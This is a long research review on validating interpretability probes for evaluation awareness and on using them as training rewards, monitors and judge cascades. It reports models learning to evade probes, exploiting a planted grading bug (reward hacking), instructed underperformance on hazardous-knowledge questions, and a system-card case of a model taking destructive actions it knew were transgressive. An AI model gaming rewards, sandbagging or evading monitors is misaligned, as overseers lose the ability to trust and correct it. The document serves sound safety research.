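A probe that responds only to the intended property may still detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property was the same in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still sometimes recover the property from the activations. In other experiments, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and subtracting the directions they found. High probe accuracy didn't reliably mean that removing the property would hurt the model's predictions.

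Ablation, which removes a direction from the model's internal state, tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on that direction. If the behaviour changes much more than it does after removing random directions of similar size, the model was probably using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may also store it elsewhere.

Steering tests whether adding the direction can change behaviour. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a separate language model compared pairs of steered replies, shown in random order. Its judgments matched the intended state 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state, with a median of 82%. But steering can cause a behaviour that the model normally produces through a different mechanism, particularly when the added vector is large. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the strongest steering added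 a vector as large as the average activation, and some settings made Qwen3-32B return empty replies.

Steering and agreement tests can also give different results. Heidari and colleagues' probe barely predicted the judge's scores, but steering along it raised the average score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. So the direction can make a model talk about being tested, even though it barely predicts when the model will do so without steering.

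Nguyen and colleagues' steering had the opposite result. They instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along their awareness probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%. They suggest that when the model underperforms, it doesn't use the representation their probe detects. They tried only two strengths in each direction, so the steering may instead have been too weak.

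### Why a causal effect doesn't settle the name

Nguyen and colleagues also steered the model with individual features from a sparse autoencoder. The best feature recovered 25%. Another, labeled as representing Japanese emoticons and cute expressions, recovered about 22%, bringing accuracy to roughly 25%. It is hard to believe that this feature represents awareness of a test, and steering with it may have just interfered with the instruction to underperform. Nguyen and colleagues are unsure whether any of the features changed the model's beliefs or only added noise.

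The same doubt applies when the effect is as expected. Heidari and colleagues' prompts included "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Their direction might represent being tested, talking to a machine, or the general topic of AI evaluation. Adding any of these could make a model mention evaluations more often. To separate the first two, a researcher could compare the direction's readings when the model talks to a human examiner and when it talks to an automated customer-service system with a real request. If the direction represents being tested, the reading should be higher with the examiner.

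A causal test helps show which name fits a direction only if the possible names predict different effects. For example, adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse, but the two had different effects when models were asked whether a request could cause harm. To test a direction named for evaluation awareness, a researcher could steer the model along it during a conversation about testing somebody else's system. If the direction represents the topic of evaluations, the model should discuss them more. If it represents awareness of being evaluated, the model should treat its own conversation as a test, perhaps by behaving more cautiously.

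### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Saying that a model is aware of a test is close to saying that it believes it is being tested. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

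Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

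Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If the probe indicates that the model believes it is being tested, the probe should also indicate that the model disbelieves the opposite claim, and rewording either claim shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. But coherence alone isn't enough to show that a probe reads the model's beliefs, since a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also give fairly coherent readings.

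Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. The instruction-following probes that failed on new types of instruction would do badly by this standard. Awareness probes also have mixed results. Devbunova's classified none of the harmful requests as tests, while Nguyen and colleagues' classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four deception datasets as tests. The models and datasets differed, so the comparison doesn't show which probe was wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical requirement. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs about a new subject.

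The use requirement is that the model draws on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose a model represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry as true, and recommends taking one in the rain. If researchers push its activation for that claim towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is some evidence of use. In general, it is hard to predict how a belief should affect behaviour, because the effect also depends on the model's goals. A true belief about being tested could help an honest model explain its situation or help a deceptive one decide when to behave well.

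Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong. They consider it redundant for truth, since a model that represents truth can always assign a statement the wrong value. For evaluation awareness, the criterion suggests testing whether a probe follows the model's belief when that belief is mistaken. The probe should give a high reading when the model mistakes a real user for an examiner, and a low one when the model mistakes a realistic test for real use. Devbunova's exam-style user messages might be examples of the first case, but only if other evidence shows that the model took them for a test.

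That evidence is hard to get. Telling a model that it is being tested could change its belief, or it could just lead the model to play a role, as Smith and colleagues warn. Either way, the model's answers wouldn't necessarily show what it believed beforehand.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the least new data, since a failure there can save the cost of the later ones:

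1. Choose the layer, token and threshold on one set of prompts, and measure performance on another. This rules out a good score that came from searching many options.
2. Repeat the whole procedure with random labels or randomly reversed differences, including the search over layers. If the real probe does clearly better, memorising and the search itself can't explain its score.
3. Try to predict the labels from word counts, length and layout. If these do poorly, simple surface features are an unlikely explanation for the probe's success. If they do well, the prompts can't show whether the probe reads anything deeper.
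4. Vary each plausible confound separately from the state, and compare the effect with that of harmless edits. This rules out the confounds tested, such as layout, but no others.
5. Rebuild the probe with different wordings and apply it to new subjects. If the readings agree, they are unlikely to come from one researcher's choice of prompt.
6. Compare the readings with independent evidence of the state, including cases where the model is mistaken about its situation. This rules out a probe that reads the facts of the situation instead of the model's impression of them.
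7. Predict the behaviour of the unmodified model on new prompts, and check that the probe improves on a prediction from the text alone. This rules out a state that the model represents but that has no connection with what it does.
8. Steer along the direction and ablate it, using random directions for comparison and scoring the replies from their text. A specific effect rules out the possibility that the direction merely accompanies the cause of the behaviour.
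9. Find a situation in which the remaining candidate names predict different effects, and repeat the intervention there. This is the test that can rule out a direction with a real effect but the wrong name.

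## What happens when a model is trained on the check?

A probe can pass all of these tests and still fail as a training signal, because the tests use text the model wrote before training, and training changes what it writes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward is the probe's score, training also reinforces replies that the probe scores highly by mistake.

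Take an invented model that writes three kinds of warm-up plan for the user with bad knees:

| Plan | Share of plans | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 0.8 |
| Unsafe | 38% | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, but opens with a remark about sore knees | 2% | 0.95 |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and with a threshold of 0.5 it misgrades only 2% of the plans, which would be good enough for many evaluations. But the third kind of plan earns the highest reward. If training continues until the model writes only that kind, the average score rises from 0.575 to 0.95 while the share of safe plans falls from 60% to zero. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

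Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems where it could earn the reward by cheating. They penalised replies that a monitor flagged. Some monitors were real probes or LLM judges, and others were artificial, made by flipping correct labels at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. The LLM judges also lost accuracy during training, so the problem isn't limited to monitors that read activations.

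### Training a model to correct its own claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire made the most detailed attempt to reward a model based on an internal reading on an open-ended task. They wanted Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history, and they call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards.

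Gemma first answered about 21,000 questions, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about five million checkable claims, or 65 per answer, and checked each one twice using web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and marked 23% as unsupported. The other 12% stayed undecided, often because the two checks disagreed. The two probes described earlier were trained on these labels, one to locate claims and one to estimate whether each claim is false.

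When the second probe gives a claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the system returns the claim to Gemma to keep, retract or correct. Gemma was bad at this before training. It kept 39% of the claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error. Retractions are easier because the model only has to withdraw the right part of the claim, which it did in 69% of attempts.

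Gemini also graded these attempts, and two more probes learned to predict its grades, one for corrections and one for retractions. The probes' scores became the reward. During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed each new correction or retraction, and the probes used the copy's activations. The model in training therefore couldn't raise its reward by changing its activations without changing its words, but it could still earn a reward for words that the probes misjudged.

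Prasad and colleagues added other constraints for that reason. The original Gemma also served as an LLM judge of the text itself. An illegible reply earned −0.2, and a reply that was too vague earned nothing, whatever the probe's score. Retractions earned about a third less than corrections with the same score, and an adjustable penalty pushed the model towards three corrections for every two retractions. Otherwise, the model might have learned to retract everything. A further penalty, based on KL divergence, discouraged large differences between the model's word probabilities and those of a reference copy.

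### Where the 58% comes from

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on held-out questions. Prasad and colleagues divide this into parts of 10, 35 and 13 percentage points. Averages over their three training runs show what the parts mean:

| Stage | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, writing without help | 15.8 |
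| Trained model, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful corrections and retractions | 7.4 |

Only the first 10 points reflect a change in how the model writes without help. The next 35 arise because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once it contains corrections. The last 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves. They resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but spoiled about 0.9 true ones, which the calculation counts as new errors. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 candidate responses, and the reward probes helped choose one.

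Much of the improvement didn't require training. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims with the same detecting probes and its own corrections inserted.

As a side effect, training also made the model less likely to keep true claims that the detecting probe had wrongly flagged. The original Gemma kept 29% to 44% of these claims, depending on the run. The trained model kept almost none, presumably because training never rewarded keeping a claim.

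False alarms and missed claims were fairly common in use. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In the full system with inserted corrections, 85% of its flags were right (precision) and it caught 56% of the false claims (recall). Unlike AUROC, both figures depend on the threshold, which nobody had tuned for this use. The task was also harder because another probe now located the claims instead of Gemini. Changes in the model's activations seem to have mattered less, since without inserted corrections the system caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's.

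The main benefit was lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The $3,818 apparently excludes the cost of Gemini's original labelling, which is large but doesn't grow with further training.

The probes also did better than Gemma's own written judgments. Prasad and colleagues had the original model generate 256 candidate responses to each hallucination, then chose among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's written grades from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information missing from its written grades. But the probes had been trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma had only a prompt, so some of the lead may come from that training.

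Gemini labelled the training data and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools, so it would tend to miss any mistakes the probes had learned from it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report extensive manual checks of the claims, their labels and the grades given to corrections. These checks make gross errors less likely, though independent labels for the final answers would have been a stronger test.

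The trained model does not seem to have avoided errors by saying less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so general writing quality seems to have changed little.

### A probe that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a much worse result in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. They used a model with half a billion parameters and an arithmetic game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check each answer, so they could see when the probe was wrong.

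The researchers first trained the model with the program's verdict as the reward. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer was right. Using the probe only to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

They then continued training for 100 steps with the probe's score as the reward. The score and the accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps. By the end, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. Accuracy on the first answer in each reply fell by 31 points. The probe had learned from examples in which correct answers tended to come with an orderly style of reasoning. In a second run, which began from an earlier version of the model, every reply ended up with that style, and the style was then only weakly related to correctness.

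The same probe did no harm when it had less influence. In one design, the reward was

$$r=v\times p,$$

where $p$ is the probe's score and $v$ is the program's verdict: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if there is no readable answer. A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 earns 0.5. In another design, the probe picked four of every eight attempts, and the model learned only from those, with the program still supplying the reward. Accuracy didn't fall in either case, and the small gains weren't statistically reliable. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe's score as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to make updates less noisy without changing what the training favours. They didn't test this.

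Both tested designs rely on a program that has the right answer, which isn't available for an open-ended task. The probe carries over most directly to choosing among finished replies, where it affects which reply the user sees but not what the model learns. The experiment is also small, since Yeung and Ramaswamy tried the probe as a reward only on this task and only at the smaller of their two model sizes.

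### Which differences between the designs matter?

Models trained against a probe can learn to evade it. The design seems to affect how likely this is and whether training still improves the behaviour.

Wong and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination in Qwen3-4B as it learned to write short biographies, where it could increase its reward by inventing details. Their probe used the activations of the model being trained. A simple penalty based on the probe had no effect, and their improved design reduced hallucination by only 9%. Replacing the probe with a strong LLM judge reduced it by 86.2%. The probe detected 68% of hallucinations in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model changed. In a medical task, where the model learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, the improved probe design worked almost as well as the judge.

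*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, used a more direct method. The researchers calculated how to change the model's weights to lower the probe's score, instead of turning the score into a reward. With frozen probes, the score improved but the unwanted behaviour mostly remained. When they refitted the probes after every update, by running the same labelled examples through the changed model, training reduced harmful answers and improved honesty. Behaviour sometimes changed in ways a developer might not expect. One model, which had previously had its refusals removed, responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". A refusal check would have marked this harmless answer as a failure.

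| Study | Activations the probe uses | Probe's role | Other constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Copy of the original model, never updated | Nearly all of the reward | Judges of legibility and detail, KL penalty | Fewer false claims |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Copy updated every round | The whole reward | Small KL penalty | Accuracy fell by 25 points |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies | Model in training | Penalty, or a filter on replies | Rewards for detail, accuracy and quality, KL penalty | Slightly less hallucination |
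| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Model in training | Direct target for the weights | KL penalty on ordinary requests | Worked only with updated probes |

The hallucination system may have worked because it used a fixed copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same arrangement to reward a model for writing good practice tasks, so the reward depends only on a task's text, not on the activations of the model being trained. But a fixed copy can't be the whole explanation, because training in the arithmetic game exploited a style of writing that a probe on a fixed copy would probably have rewarded too. The judges of legibility and detail may also have helped the hallucination system, and so may its narrow task of correcting one claim at a time. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

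Choosing how much influence to give a probe also involves a trade-off. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the probe's readings drifted more when its penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in magnitude). Small penalties didn't stop the cheating. Dropping flagged replies from training instead of penalising them avoided the drift but didn't always prevent cheating. *Drop the Act* (2026) also used a probe as a filter, and reduced the reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. The frozen probe still identified this reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000 in one set of coding tests.

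### Probes can drift without being a target

A probe can also stop working when nobody trains against it, because any further training may change how the model represents the property. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models with rewards that a program could check, without using the probe's score. Afterwards, the probe's average AUROC outside the training domain was 0.376. This is below the chance level of 0.5, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone.

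In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers could repair them without new labels. The method is to run the same texts through the old and new versions of the model, pair up the activations, and find a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$x_{\text{old}}\approx A\,x_{\text{new}}+b.$$

The old probe then takes $A\,x_{\text{new}}+b$ as input instead of $x_{\text{new}}$. This restored its performance in all nine cases tested, so the information was still present, but in a different form.

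Other probes have still worked well after training. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe before ordinary reinforcement learning and applied it to the model afterwards. Its AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted on the trained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe frozen before reinforcement learning remained informative even in models that had come to write the same verdict every time. Longer training, or training that lets a model move further from its starting point, probably causes more drift, but these studies don't test that directly.

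### Should interpretability enter training at all?

Some AI safety researchers think developers should not use interpretability tools in training. Developers already train models to behave well, so they need other evidence that the training worked, and readings of the model's internal state could provide it. If developers also train on those readings and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or the tool may have stopped detecting the problem. They would need another tool to find out which. Critics call training on these readings "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire's plans and argues that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

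Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that naive training against a probe teaches a model to evade the probe. It argues that better designs can avoid this, and suggests using lightweight interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. It also acknowledges that the two sets of tools may share assumptions about how models work, which would make the test less independent. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these methods, but says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

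*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends the research without endorsing its use in frontier models. It argues that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal readings are a worse proxy than text. Internal readings might also help with goals that are hard to specify from behaviour, such as getting a model to behave well whether or not it knows it is being watched. The author adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved useful as an independent test, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

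A commenter replied that developers tend to assume a useful method is safe until somebody proves otherwise, so they might adopt it before anyone had a detector that the training couldn't have compromised. The author answered that interpretability includes more than one method, so others may still work if linear probes stop working. This is possible, but it gives a developer little reassurance until someone has tested those other methods on the trained model.

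The disagreement is easiest to test with probes that developers refit during training. The post's author expects these to work better than frozen probes but to do more damage, by eventually making the model's internal states hard to probe at all. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitted probes did work better, but a fresh probe trained afterwards was about as accurate as one trained on the original model. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and much longer training might still cause the damage the author predicts.

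Prasad and colleagues' reward probes also kept working after training. When the team ran them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the chosen corrections and retractions still resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged claims. The team calls this "only a first data point". It is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using the same probe, but the critics' main concern is whether a different tool, not used in the training, would still find a problem that the probe had missed.

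## What can the check add to grading the output?

A probe that still works after training is worth adding to an evaluation only if it catches failures that the output grader misses. To test this, an evaluator needs responses whose reference labels came from neither the probe nor the grader. The evaluator then compares how many failures the grader catches alone and with the probe, at the same false positive rate.

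Adding a second check that can flag responses will nearly always seem to help unless the false positive rate is held fixed. Suppose an LLM judge grades 100 unsafe warm-up plans and 1,000 safe ones. It catches 80 of the unsafe plans and wrongly flags 50 safe ones, a false positive rate of 5%. If the evaluator adds a probe and fails every plan that either of them flags, the number of unsafe plans caught can't fall, but the number of false alarms will probably rise. For a fair comparison, the evaluator could raise the judge's threshold until it wrongly flags only 30 safe plans and catches 76 unsafe ones. The probe can then add up to 20 false alarms without taking the total above 50. If the probe also catches 12 unsafe plans that the judge missed, the pair catches 88, which is better than the judge alone. If the only unsafe plans it flags are ones the judge has already caught, the pair catches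 76, which is worse.

Both of these probes could have the same AUROC, because AUROC doesn't take the judge's verdicts into account. Comparing the probe with the judge doesn't show whether the probe adds anything either. McKenzie and colleagues' best LLM monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 43% for their best probe. The LLM was the better choice if only one could be used, but the probe might still have caught cases that the LLM missed. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter monitor that did worse than the probe gave better results than either alone. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that the two make different mistakes. The test labels weren't independent of the probe, though, because both relied on GPT-4o.

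### A near-perfect probe that added nothing

A 2026 experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, produced an excellent probe with no practical value. The experimenter trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic problems to be solved from left to right. The grading program had a planted bug that made it also accept the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus.

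At first the model never found the loophole. The experimenter then printed the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", included an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

A linear probe separated the cheating replies from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998 on new prompts. It passed the shuffled-label control, where the score was 0.54. But a program that checked whether the answer repeated the number in the prompt was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding every number produces a larger total. The probe also gave little early warning. Its AUROC was only 0.565 at the last token of the prompt. It reached 0.996 on the first few tokens of the reply, but by then the model had usually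 written its answer.

The experimenter also tried to produce cheating that would be harder to spot, by accepting only answers that came with several lines of working. The model did the sums honestly instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The result comes from one very small model, with a single training run for each version of the task. It also depends on having an exact test of the output, which open-ended tasks lack by definition. A probe has more room to improve on a judge that sometimes misses a harmful exercise than on a string match that is never wrong. In the hallucination experiment, for example, using probes to choose corrections led to successful ones more often than using Gemma's own written grades. Still, the null result is a good reason to try the simplest text check before building a probe.

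### Predicting success before the model writes

Before the model has written anything, there is no output to grade, so the alternative to a probe is a prediction based on the question alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict success on maths and coding problems, and compared them with two classifiers that didn't use the model's activations, one based on the words in the question and the other on its length.

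On 5,000 questions from the benchmark MATH, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.761 for the word-based classifier and 0.68 for the length classifier. So the activations contained extra information, but the words alone gave about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over chance. On coding problems for a DeepSeek model, however, the word-based classifier scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

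Lugoloobi and colleagues used these predictions to decide which model should answer each question. They had five options, including one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort. For question $x$, the router picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x)-\lambda c_i,$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that option $i$ will succeed, $c_i$ is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose $\lambda=0.2$, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their chances of success are 0.85 and 0.92, their values are 0.83 and 0.72, so the cheap model gets the question. If the chances are 0.60 and 0.92, the values are 0.58 and 0.72, and the expensive model gets it.

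On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. But much of that saving didn't require a probe, since always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort gave 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, compared with the router's 92.1% for $12.56. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, which has only 30 questions, the router matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy at 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about as accurate as the router and cost slightly less.

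Longer reasoning seemed to weaken the signal. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

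The signal didn't weaken on MATH. The largest fall was on AIME, where the model at high effort failed only two questions, so the 0.375 depends entirely on how the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network partly recovered the lost signal, with an average of 0.76 at high effort. That improvement also comes from the two AIME failures, since the network did worse than the linear probe on both other sets.

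A separate set of 2,975 questions from the AMC, a competition for secondary school students, provides better evidence of a decline. The AUROC on these questions fell from 0.793 to 0.691 as reasoning effort increased. The questions also had difficulty ratings based on how students had done. A probe could predict these ratings about equally well at every level of effort, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84, but the correlation for predictions of the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. One possible reason is that with more reasoning, success depends more on what happens after the model starts writing.

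A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. To predict success on open-ended tasks, an evaluator would need new labels or a probe that transfers. These probes often transferred poorly even within maths. At medium effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.540 on MATH, compared with 0.850 for one trained on MATH.

### When the two verdicts disagree

Once the model has written its answer, the evaluator has two verdicts, one from the text and one from the activations. They can combine in four ways:

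| Output verdict | Internal verdict | What it may mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The response succeeded, or both checks share a blind spot | Read a small random sample |
| Pass | Fail | The text hides a problem, the model succeeded by luck, or the probe is wrong | Have a human compare the reply with other evidence, such as tool logs |
| Fail | Pass | The model tried and made a mistake, or the grader is wrong | Have a human regrade the text, then look for a gap in the model's ability |
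| Fail | Fail | The response failed, or the same surface feature misled both checks | Count it as a failure, and read a sample to find the cause |

Human review is usually most useful where the judge and the probe disagree. Suppose they answer the same question about 1,000 responses and disagree on 100. The judge is wrong on 40 of those 100, and on 18 of the 900 where the two agree. Reviewing the 100 disagreements would find 40 of the judge's mistakes, while reviewing 100 random responses would find about six. But reviewing only the disagreements would miss the 18 mistakes that the judge and probe share, so reviewers should also read some of the responses on which they agree.

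The two checks can disagree and both be right. For example, a plan can be well meant but contain a bad exercise, and the internal verdict then helps to explain the failure. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar case. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analysis of its internal state indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. A behavioural test would record the same failure whether or not the model knew it was breaking the rules, but teaching it the rules would help only if it didn't know them.

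For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a four-way comparison of this kind. It looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested, both in the text and in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, gives these shares of the turns in the main behavioural tests:

| Where the signs appeared | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Neither | 83.0% |
| Activations only | 6.5% |
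| Text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear from the activations | 9.4% |

Someone who read only the text would have missed most of the cases that the internal method found. But the method also missed most of the clearest cases, where the model mentioned being tested. These made up 1.1% of the turns that Anthropic could classify, and the activations showed awareness in only about a quarter of them. Either the method misses a lot, or a model can write about a test without being in the state that the method detects. The 6.5% figure is therefore a reason to investigate, but not a reliable measure of hidden awareness.

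### Sending only uncertain cases to a judge

One way to combine the two checks is a cascade, in which the probe scores every response and the judge reads only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues define a cascade with two thresholds. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the response passes. If it is at or above the upper one, the response fails. The judge decides the cases in between. With $c_p$ as the cost of the probe, $c_J$ as the average cost of the judge on the cases it reads, and $u$ as the share of cases between the thresholds, the expected cost per response is

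$$c_p+u\,c_J.$$

Suppose the probe costs 0.001 cents per response, the judge costs 2 cents, and only the 8% of responses where the probe is uncertain go to the judge. The expected cost per response is $0.001+0.08\times2=0.161$ cents, or about $16 for 10,000 responses, compared with $200 for sending them all to the judge.

A cascade can also be more accurate than the judge if the two have different weaknesses. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, their preferred probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash made quite different errors:

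| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks that used known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Wrongly flagged harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |

On the weighted error measure described earlier, Flash had an error of 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of cases went to Flash. Sending more than that increased the error, presumably because Flash's answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

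The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving. Most of the error bars overlapped. Kramár and colleagues also drew their cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. They don't consider this a serious problem because they varied only one setting.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the judge the cases closest to the median probe score, then averaged the probe's and judge's scores for those cases. With a budget for 20% of cases, the judge would read those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This makes sense on their test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes. But if only 1% of responses are in the target state, the median response is almost certainly negative, and the doubtful cases are near the 99th percentile. An evaluator should therefore place the uncertain range around the threshold, as Kramár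 and colleagues do.

A cascade cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If 9,000 of 10,000 responses fall below the lower threshold and 0.5% of those 9,000 are unsafe, the cascade passes 45 unsafe responses, however good the judge is. To estimate the number of these mistakes, the evaluator also has to send a random sample of the confident cases to a human.

### Correcting an estimate with a few labels

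Evaluators often want to know how common a state is, not which responses are in it. Prediction-powered inference can estimate the frequency from many probe verdicts and a small number of human labels.

Suppose a probe flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled responses. Humans label another 400, which the evaluator draws at random from the same pool. The probe flags 13% of the 400, but the humans find the state in only 9%. The probe has overcounted by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is $12-(13-9)=8\%$. In symbols,

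$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of unlabelled responses that the probe flags, $m$ is the number of labelled responses, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the probe's verdict and the human label for response $j$ (1 if in the state, 0 if not).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate for yes-or-no labels. Their formula is for LLM judges but applies equally to probes. If $n$ is the number of unlabelled responses, $p$ the share that the probe flags, $\theta$ the true share and $d$ the share on which the probe and the human labels disagree, it simplifies to

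$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-(p-\theta)^2}{m}.$$

With labels alone, the variance is $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. The first term above is small when there are many unlabelled responses, so the method needs fewer labels if the probe's errors vary less than the labels do.

Two hypothetical probes show the difference. Each flags 52 of the 400 labelled responses, and humans find the state in 36 of the 400. The better probe is correct on 32 of its flags and misses 4 cases, so it disagrees with the humans on 24 responses, or 6%. The worse probe is correct on only 20 and misses 16, so it disagrees on 48, or 12%. Both lead to the same corrected estimate of 8%, but the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 1.25 percentage points with the better probe and 1.75 with the worse one. The 400 labels alone give a standard error of 1.43. The better probe therefore reduces the standard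 error as much as about 120 extra labels would, while an evaluator would do better to ignore the worse one.

In this example, the probe helps only if it disagrees with the humans on less than about 8% of responses. This is a demanding standard when the state is rare, since a probe that never flagged anything would disagree on only 9%.

A tuned version of the method gives a weak probe less influence:

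$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{lab}}),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat Y,Y)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

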